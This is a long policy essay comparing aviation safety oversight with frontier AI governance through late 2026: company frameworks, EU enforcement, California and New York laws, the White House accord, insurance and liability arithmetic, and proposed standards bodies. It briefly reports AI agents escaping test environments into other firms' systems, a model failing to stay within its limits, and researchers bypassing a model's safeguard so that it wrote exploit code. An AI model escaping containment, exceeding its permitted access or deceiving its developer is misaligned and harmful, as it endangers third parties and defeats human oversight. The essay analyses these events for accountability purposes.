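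In 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80 per cent in ten years, and airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to work towards it. The team studied past accidents and estimated how much risk each possible remedy would remove. For example, if flying into the ground accounted for 40 per cent of the risk of death, and 80 per cent of aircraft carried a warning device that prevented 90 per cent of those accidents, the device would remove about 29 per cent of the total risk (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8). The team adopted the remedies that removed the most risk at a reasonable cost.

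The FAA has said that the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. The calculation adjusts for growth in traffic, but the choice of years can distort the result. Airline accidents are so rare that one or two crashes account for most of the deaths in a bad year, as in 1996, when TWA 800 and ValuJet 592 killed 340 people between them. A comparison that starts near a bad year will show a larger fall. The FAA credits new aircraft and regulations along with the team's work, and some of the team's remedies overlapped with legal requirements. In 2000, for instance, the FAA required airliners to carry better equipment for warning pilots about terrain.

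The team probably does not deserve credit for the whole 83 per cent, but the improvement was real and it lasted. After a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, American airlines went almost 16 years without another major fatal crash.

That run ended in January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found in existing records that airliners and helicopters had come close to one another near the airport more than 15,000 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The reporting had worked in a sense, but nobody with the power to move the helicopter route had acted on it.

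### Why the same industry did well and badly

In both the successes and the failures, the people closest to the work knew something important, and the company could not have run safely without them. The cases differ in the consequences those people faced for speaking up and in who heard them.

| Arrangement | Who knew | What speaking up could cost them | Who heard it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
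| Boeing's delegated unit before the crashes | Authorised representatives | Their standing with the employer that paid them | Mostly Boeing's managers | Boeing kept a design that depended on one sensor |
| NASA's reporting system | Pilots and others | Little, and it could spare them a penalty | NASA, then the whole industry | Airlines learn from one another's mistakes |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team | Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA | Little, since all the airlines shared the problem | Members able to change their own practices, and a regulator able to require changes | A likely contribution to the fall in deaths |
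| Boeing's reports to its board, 2022–23 | Managers | Perhaps some embarrassment | Directors | The board knew about faulty stamping, but it continued |
| Records of close calls near Reagan National | Controllers and analysts | Little | The FAA | The helicopter route stayed the same |

Protecting the people who report seems necessary, but the last two rows show that it is not sufficient. Someone also has to be able to order a change and have a reason to do it. A pilot's report about a confusing approach seldom threatens anyone's profits, and redrawing a chart is cheap. A report that a new airliner needs a second sensor, or that its pilots need a simulator course, puts a great deal of money at risk. Under delegation, the firm's own staff are expected to report that kind of news, so they need stronger protection than pilots in a reporting scheme do, but they have mostly had weaker protection.

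One improvement would be to end Boeing's control over representatives' pay and promotion. The FAA could set their salaries and charge the company a fee to cover them, and it could require its own approval for any decision to move or dismiss them. They would still be Boeing engineers with Boeing colleagues, and some good engineers might not want a job that cut them off from promotion in the rest of the company. But Boeing could no longer quietly punish the people the FAA depends on.

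A cheaper step would be for the FAA to take over the survey Boeing ran in 2016, repeat it every year with anonymous answers, and publish the results. Boeing asked its representatives about undue pressure while the MAX was going through certification, and more than a third of those who replied said they felt it. The House committee got the results from a whistleblower, after two MAX crashes had killed 346 people. An annual FAA survey would give the agency a reason to take work back from a unit before an accident happened.

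## Which came first in AI

Developers of frontier AI wrote their first safety policies when no law required them to, whereas American aircraft makers have worked under federal rules since 1926. However, governments were already asking AI companies for promises when the first policy appeared, so AI is a weaker example of firms leading than it seems. By December 2026 the European Union, several American states and the White House had each responded to company practice in a different way.

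### The first frameworks

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels and required stricter security and testing at each higher level. Anthropic pledged to pause training or delay a release if its models became too capable for its safeguards. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated the risk medium or lower after safeguards, and would keep developing one only if it rated the risk high or lower. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024.

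Two months before Anthropic's policy, seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Britain then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests for any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

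Some of the content also came from outside the companies. Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It credited advice from ARC Evals, the non-profit testing group that later became METR.

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Each promised to publish a framework defining which risks were intolerable before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies would choose their own thresholds, and nobody could penalise one that broke its commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies. Governments had helped turn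 the practice of a few companies into an expectation for the whole industry, but they had not yet made it compulsory.

### The European code of practice

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before Anthropic's policy. That draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, but legislators added them during negotiations and settled the text in December 2023. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. It left the details to a code of practice.

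Independent experts drafted the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Under its safety chapter, each signatory commits to writing a framework that sets risk tiers, matches safeguards to them and says who is responsible. The companies' own frameworks already included these elements. The experts added duties owed to the regulator, such as reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Signatories also promise to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable, though each company still proposes its own test of what is acceptable. This promise is close to the 2023 pause pledge, but companies now make it to a public authority.

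Companies don't have to sign the code. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects a developer either to sign or to comply with the code's three chapters in another way. Meta refused to sign. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed.

### A company policy and a Californian law

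In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety protocols and outside audits, and asked a group of experts for advice instead. A milder bill, SB 53, began in January 2025. Its early versions mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added a duty to publish a safety framework in July, after the experts had reported. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a Senate vote of 37–0 in May, before that change, and a final vote of 29–8 in September. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety.

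The legislature was open about taking the idea from developers' existing practice. In the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". They wanted a law because some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient.

Anthropic's policy, in the version that applied when the legislature voted (2.2, from May 2025), makes a useful comparison.

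| Subject | Anthropic's policy | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Sets thresholds, for example for help with biological weapons | The company must describe its own thresholds |
| Safeguards | Requires stronger security and protection against misuse at each threshold | The company must describe its own safeguards |
| Decision to release | Chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve it | The company must describe how it reviews the risks before release or extensive internal use |
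| Outsiders | Experts advise on tests, and a third party reviews procedures about once a year | The company must describe how it uses third parties, but needs no audit |
| Changes to the policy | The board approves them and the company publishes them | The company must publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Incidents | Staff prepare internal procedures | The company must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days |
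| Employees who raise concerns | Can report breaches anonymously inside the company | The company may not retaliate, and a large one must provide an anonymous channel |
| Inadequate safeguards | The company pauses training | No duty to pause |
| Breaking the policy | No outside penalty | Up to $1m per violation |

The first five rows mostly follow company practice. California even lets companies publish their risk assessments in a system card, the report that developers were already issuing with new models. But the state took one important detail, the law's compute threshold, from Biden's order. The law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same figure and almost the same wording as in the order.

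The state added incident reports, legal protection for whistleblowers, and fines. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with revenue above $500m a year must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own frameworks.

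But the law defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophe, which is a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers theft or loss of control of a model if someone is hurt, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, the developer would probably have to report it only if the agent had deceived the developer in that way.

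California leaves the most important choices to the company. The state requires it to write rules and can fine it for breaking them, as in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme of enforced self-regulation. In that scheme, however, the regulator can send weak rules back, whereas no Californian official has to approve a company's framework. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, which is an odd incentive for a safety law to create.

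The fines are also small for companies of this size. In the earlier invented example, a safety control left the firm 8m a year worse off. If those were dollars, a single $1m penalty would not make the control worthwhile for the firm, even if it were certain to be caught. The attorney general would have to prove at least eight separate violations a year for the fines to match the $8m. Publicity may deter a company more than the fine, since customers and investors would learn that it had broken a promise.

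### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a replacement that Axios called "nearly verbatim" to SB 53, according to the newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*. The final version gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and sets penalties of up to $3m. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also builds on the companies' frameworks.

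The newsletter summarizes the change in New York as "mandatory safety duties out, transparency requirements in". It also reports that Leading the Future, an industry political committee, paid for attack ads against one of the bill's sponsors. So company practice may have limited how strict the law could be, as well as supplying its text. OSHA did better in 1992, when it made its chemical safety standard stricter in several ways than the industry practice it drew on. The state laws still help safety because they cover large developers that never published a framework or published a poor one, and those companies cannot withdraw when it suits them.

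### Company rules under pressure in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

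A reasonable argument for this is that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, it bears all the losses and the public may be no safer. But the same argument applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The main change since then was that Anthropic had more to lose by keeping it.

SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the rewrite. Anthropic had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law, and described the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. If it had weakened the compliance document instead, California could only have required it to publish and explain the change. The European code is a firmer constraint, because Anthropic's commitment under it to proceed only when the risks are acceptable still applies. That commitment began in company policy, which no longer contains it.

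Later in the year, both companies stopped work they could have continued. Their agents had got out of test environments and reached other organisations' systems. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, would reach the "critical" risk level in the company's own framework, and that OpenAI had paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training. OpenAI also put its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

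OpenAI stopped again in September after another incident. The Press Trust of India quoted OpenAI's plan to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a finished model.) The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI had set.

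These pauses are the best recent evidence that firms can govern themselves. No regulator ordered them, and delaying a flagship product is expensive. OpenAI's framework probably played a part, since it requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level. But written pledges did not reliably predict what companies did, as Anthropic paused some of its work six months after giving up its promise to pause.

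The companies also decided for themselves when to stop, how much to stop and when to start again. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. The companies made these decisions after embarrassing public incidents, while legislators were asking questions, so the pauses don't show how they would respond to a danger that only their own staff had seen.

### Europe's powers since August 2026

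The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission had no way to enforce them for a year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

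For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600m. If the company expected a 1.3 per cent chance of that fine, this would be enough to close the 8m gap in the invented example, taken here as euros (600m × 0.0133 = 8m). The Commission would rarely impose the maximum, but the threat is still far greater than California's.

The Commission still needs people who can find violations. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that it set up an enforcement team of 38 just before its powers began. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose AI by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Pour Demain and other groups also wrote to EU leaders in November, warning that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Their letter, summarised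 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asks for staff who can verify companies' claims about their test results and computing power.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler found them more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, and it later asked for more detail. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

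Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these powers.

How far those powers reach could depend on whether the Act applies to a model still in testing. The Act has exemptions for research, and some lawyers argue that it does not. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model escaped and affected the European market. On that reading, the Commission can act after an escape but has trouble checking beforehand whether the test was secure. KultureGeek points to a duty in the Act to assess and reduce the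 risks of developing a model, which would support earlier intervention. The companies may well take the question to court.

### Washington's voluntary agreements

Federal policy has gone back and forth. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In December 2025 he signed an order setting up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. His administration then became more interested in testing because new models were getting better at hacking. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government evaluate their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

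On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The administration finished its framework for these reviews by 1 August, as the order required, but would not say whether it would publish the framework. Companies that had not been at the briefing therefore had to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms, a problem that Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* raised at the time.

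Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
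2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord's signatories have in effect applied to AI a system that US law already requires for financial reporting. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of companies listed in the United States must assess their financial controls, outside auditors test the controls at larger companies, and an independent board committee hires the auditor. Congress passed the law after executives at Enron and WorldCom misled investors.

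The accord leaves out what makes the financial rules enforceable. In finance, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors, and executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts. The accord has no penalties and no supervising agency. According to National Law Review, it also sets no qualifications or independence rules for the auditors, no testing methods and no duty to publish what they find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

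The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can punish companies that deceive the public, might act against a signatory that broke its published promises. Cato likes the flexibility of this approach but worries that it gives the government too much discretion, since no text defines a "robust" control or limits the sanctions. It also notes that a new developer that had not signed would not have made these promises.

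### The December deadlines

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on the first dates. SpaceX attended in place of its subsidiary xAI. CNA (2026) carries a Reuters report that quotes the White House's statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
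| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, because on 1 January anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement".

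However, the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to have minimum standards, so an auditor may have to negotiate its contract without knowing what it will audit against. An auditor with a strong position could use that month to insist on good standards, but one that wanted to keep the client might accept whatever the company wrote. The wording on the board is also weak, because a company that aims to hold a meeting and fails has not clearly broken its promise. That would make Cato's route through the FTC harder to use.

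### Preparing for a law or avoiding one

The accord could be a step towards regulation or a substitute for it. Its text reads, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The signatories also promise to carry out the steps whether or not a law requires them. National Law Review says the accord may matter more as a model for legislation than for its current effects.

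Other evidence suggests that the companies hoped to pre-empt stricter rules by regulating themselves. In May, people at leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House partly "to avoid more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). When the period for voluntary review fell from 90 days to 30, Politico called the change a victory for the industry in its effort to avert heavier oversight.

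The timing of the deadlines is also suggestive. In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to surveys that Uuk cites from the Financial Times. The companies agreed to their first dates a month later. The new Congress will meet in January, between the two deadlines. The government's new AI task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time, within 120 days of 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

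This doesn't prove that the election caused the deadlines. A promise without dates would have needed them eventually, and the accord came before the vote. Better evidence would come from the companies' response to a federal bill that made their four layers compulsory and gave a regulator the audit reports.

### Which side came first at each level

The answer differs between the three governments, and for each of them it depends on whether "first" refers to time, content or authority.

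| | Time | Content | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The law's first draft came before the frameworks, but the code came after them | Mostly company practice, with public additions | The Commission |
| American states | Companies | Mostly company practice, with public additions | The state for reporting and keeping promises, the company for what it promises |
| US federal government | Close to a tie in 2023; companies had frameworks before the 2026 accord | Corporate auditing, which public law had shaped | The companies, under the accord |

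The entry on timing is best supported for the states, because the California legislature itself recorded that company frameworks already existed. But Anthropic wrote its first framework after public officials had started asking for commitments, so the timing doesn't show that companies would have acted without those requests.

Europe's rules departed furthest in content from what companies had been doing. Its code and California's law both start from the companies' frameworks, but only the code includes a commitment by developers not to proceed when the risks are unacceptable. New York's legislature wrote a similar limit into its bill but lost it in negotiations. This suggests that the companies' influence over content depends on their bargaining power as well as their knowledge of the technology.

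Federal authority is harder to classify than it appears in the table. The federal government cannot enforce the accord directly, but it can hurt a company in other ways. Cato mentions export controls that the government has already used against Anthropic's models. Such powers can make a company cooperate without giving it a clear safety rule to follow.

Authority in the United States could also shift quickly. SB 53 allows California to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. The accord could not qualify, because it doesn't require companies to report incidents to anyone. But if the Justice Department's lawsuits or an act of Congress removed the state laws and nothing replaced them, an American developer could withdraw its framework without breaking any American law specific to frontier AI, though it would have to answer to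 the Commission if it still sold its models in Europe.

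## What the order means for accountability when dangerous AI systems are deployed

A company that writes its own safety threshold can also change it, and it will be most tempted to do so just before a release. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in three weeks, and its testers find that the model can guide someone with ordinary computing skills through an attack on a power grid. A fix would take three months and cost the company $300m in lost sales. The rules the company works under determine who decides whether to wait and who is accountable for that decision.

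### A bad test result three weeks before release

If the company has a framework but no law requires it to follow one, its executives decide whether to deploy the system. Even if the framework requires a delay, nobody outside the company can make them follow it, and outsiders may never hear about the test.

A law like California's requires the company to follow its published framework, but the company can still change the framework and has 30 days to publish the change. It could raise its threshold on the day of the test result, launch the model 21 days later and publish the new threshold nine days after that. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by launch day, and the summary could not be misleading. A careful reader might therefore notice the problem, but by then customers would have the model.

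An industry standards body would apply a threshold that several companies had agreed on. If it received models 30 days before launch, its testers would have had this model for nine days when the company found the problem. They could refuse to approve the model, but the company could launch it anyway unless customers, insurers or the law required approval.

A public agency with the right powers could order the company to wait. The agency would still need to learn about the test, so the law would have to require the company to report it. Agency staff would also have to understand the result well enough to defend the order in court.

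| Arrangement | Who set the threshold | Who sees the evidence | Who can stop the release | Who pays if releasing was a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework alone | The company | Its staff and directors | Its executives and board | Victims, and the company if they win in court |
| Law to publish and follow a framework | The company | Staff and directors, and the public in summary | Executives and board; the state can fine the company afterwards | Victims and the company, which also owes a fine if it broke its framework |
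| Industry standards body | The member companies | The body's testers | The company, unless something makes approval compulsory | Victims and the company, and other members if the public loses trust in them all |
| Public agency | The agency, under a statute | The agency's staff | The agency | Victims and the company; the agency answers to legislators but rarely pays damages |

If the delay proves unnecessary, the company loses its $300m under all four arrangements, and customers wait three months. An agency bears neither the loss nor the wait, and it would probably get more blame for one disaster than for ten needless delays, so it may be too cautious.

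The American government has already forced a company to switch off two AI models without any published threshold for doing so. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put both under export controls. Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had found security flaws and in one case written code to exploit them. Anthropic showed that less capable rival models could do the same, but it had to switch off both models worldwide overnight. According to TechCentral, Anthropic restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that had no rules or protocol. The government clearly had authority, but the company could not have known beforehand what standard it had to meet, and outsiders had no standard by which to judge the order.

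### How likely an attack has to be

A rough calculation shows why it matters who bears the loss. Suppose a successful attack would do $40bn of damage and the three-month fix would prevent it. The company could pay at most $10bn before going bankrupt, and victims would have an even chance of winning in court. An attack would therefore cost the company $5bn on average, so waiting saves it money only if the chance of an attack is above 6 per cent ($300m ÷ $5bn).

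| Whose losses count | Average cost of an attack | Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| The company, uninsured | $5bn | 6% |
| The company, with insurance for the full $40bn | $20bn, through the premium | 1.5% |
| The company, fully insured and liable without proof of carelessness | $40bn, through the premium | 0.75% |
| Society as a whole | $40bn | 0.75% |

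If the chance is 2 per cent, the uninsured company would launch, because it would avoid a certain loss of $300m and expect to pay $100m. Society's expected loss would be $800m. These figures leave out the damage to the company's reputation, which could matter more to it than the lawsuits.

### Insurers as regulators

Insurance brings the company's interest closer to society's only if the premium rises with the risk. Otherwise it makes the company less careful, because someone else pays for the harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers can more than offset this carelessness. They can charge riskier firms more, inspect them, require precautions and make them pay part of any loss. But some insurers have charged too little in order to win business, or encouraged clients to treat precautions as a formality and hide information.

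Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm that did not fund the research, expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the customer. Markets do little to prevent these, and founders tend to be overconfident about them. He would require the few largest developers to buy catastrophe cover, ideally from one specialist mutual insurer. A developer could not use its own insurer that covered nobody else, because it would still be risking its own money. He also finds that insurance works best when the developer is liable without proof of fault, and the table shows why.

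The hard part is setting the premium, because nobody can yet measure the chance of an attack precisely enough. In the invented case, a fully insured company that is liable only if victims prove it was careless would wait if the insurer put that chance at 2 per cent, but launch at 1 per cent. Insurers also may not offer $40bn of cover, just as they would not fully cover the first reactors. If they offered $5bn on top of the company's own $10bn, waiting would save the company money only if the chance of an attack were above 4 per cent.

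Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, suggest capping liability to encourage developers to adopt safety practices certified by a federal body. They acknowledge that a cap does not limit the harm itself. A $5bn cap would raise the uninsured company's threshold from 6 to 12 per cent, so the certification would have to be good enough to replace the caution that lawsuits no longer produced.

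### An agency like the FAA

TechCentral reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a June essay for a federal agency modelled on the FAA, with statutory power to block unsafe models. A public body would then make the final decision before a release, and the company would know whom it had to satisfy.

The FAA's experience is also a warning, because the agency came to rely on Boeing's employees, some of whom knew things it didn't. An AI agency would be under similar pressure to delegate, because developers employ many of the people who understand the newest models. If it did delegate, the three-week test result might reach it only through someone whose employer wanted to launch. The agency could reduce this risk by running some tests itself and by punishing companies heavily for withholding results.

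The White House has shown little interest in such an agency. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, said "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November, when Tam's *United States* reviewed them.

Australia has gone further. On 10 November its government said it would legislate to require frontier developers to accept independent evaluations and report incidents quickly, and would create a regulator with significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published a draft law, a start date or the thresholds for which models it would cover.

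### Hassabis's proposal and the power behind FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Industry would provide most of the money, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board. The body would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Developers would at first submit them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved effective, "formalisation could quickly follow", and a model would have to pass before its developer could sell it in the United States.

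FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from public law. A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to belong to it, so expulsion can end the firm's business. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. The SEC approves most changes to FINRA's rules, can change them itself, inspects FINRA and hears appeals from firms FINRA has punished. Those firms can then appeal to a federal court.

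Until 1983, when Congress made membership compulsory, a broker could stay out of FINRA's predecessor and answer directly to the SEC. Hassabis's plan to start with voluntary testing therefore has a precedent, but even the brokers who stayed out had a regulator. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly argued that without penalties "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He said international bodies such as the Basel committee on banking worked because countries that ignored them faced real penalties.

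The courts may also limit what a private body can do alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private body probably can't use such power without government supervision. If Congress made approval by an AI standards body compulsory, it would probably have to put that body under a government agency's supervision.

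### The companies' own standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a body without that supervision. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI had already confirmed that the three were working on the idea, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

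Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, reports that the White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, so industry is going first partly at the government's request.

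The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define what companies' existing promises require, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. A federal centre already does some testing, but some members think it lacks the resources. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), the companies have approached Krishnan to be the authority's chief executive.

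Stan (2026) observes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies have not said how the authority would punish a member. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one with little loss of income. If three companies funded the new authority equally, it would lose a third of its income by expelling one. In the invented case, the authority could tell the developer to wait, but the developer could leave and launch on time. The threat of punishment would be more credible if each company paid a large deposit that it would forfeit by leaving within, say, two years.

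Accrediting auditors would be more useful. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own external auditor. There are only six signatories, so an auditor that loses one client loses a sixth of that market, which gives it a reason to please its clients. The authority could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a common fund and moving them to another company every few years. But the authority would still belong to the companies being audited, so auditors would need a right to take serious findings to a public body.

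Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest rivals writing them. He has an obvious commercial interest, but fixed testing costs favour large companies. A $20m round of tests is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $20bn and 10 per cent for one with sales of $200m. Hassabis would exempt start-ups, but the exemption would not cover mid-sized companies.

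Competition law may be a bigger obstacle. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" so that rivals could discuss safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. Several experts agreed that existing law allows some cooperation, and pointed to an official statement permitting companies to share cybersecurity information.

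Sharing the result of a dangerous test is probably safe. Three competitors would take a much greater risk by agreeing that one of them will keep a product off the market for three months, since a cartel could do the same to raise prices. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies seeking a broad exemption to slow development together, which goes well beyond Amodei's request. A public agency could order the same delay without an exemption.

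Senator Bernie Sanders wants "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". Binding rules would answer the objection that a member of an industry body can leave, but countries would take a long time to agree on them. An industry body could start sooner, and its tests might later become binding. But the body would pre-empt binding rules if legislators treated it as a reason to do nothing.

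### Peer review on the nuclear model

David Victor, a professor of public policy, proposes copying the nuclear industry's peer reviews instead. He writes in the Los Angeles Times that regulation has two jobs, learning about new risks and imposing binding rules with penalties. He sits on INPO's advisory board and thinks it succeeded because it did the first job and left the second to others. A few large American AI companies could start a similar body and expand it later.

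Companies would be reluctant to lend their best engineers to inspect a rival, or to let a rival's engineers in. Victor would therefore pay well to hire engineers who care about safety. He thinks Amodei's proposal in September to place outside evaluators permanently inside each company lacks the necessary independence. Elon Musk suggested that rival developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Rivals would be good at finding faults, but would also gain from exaggerating them.

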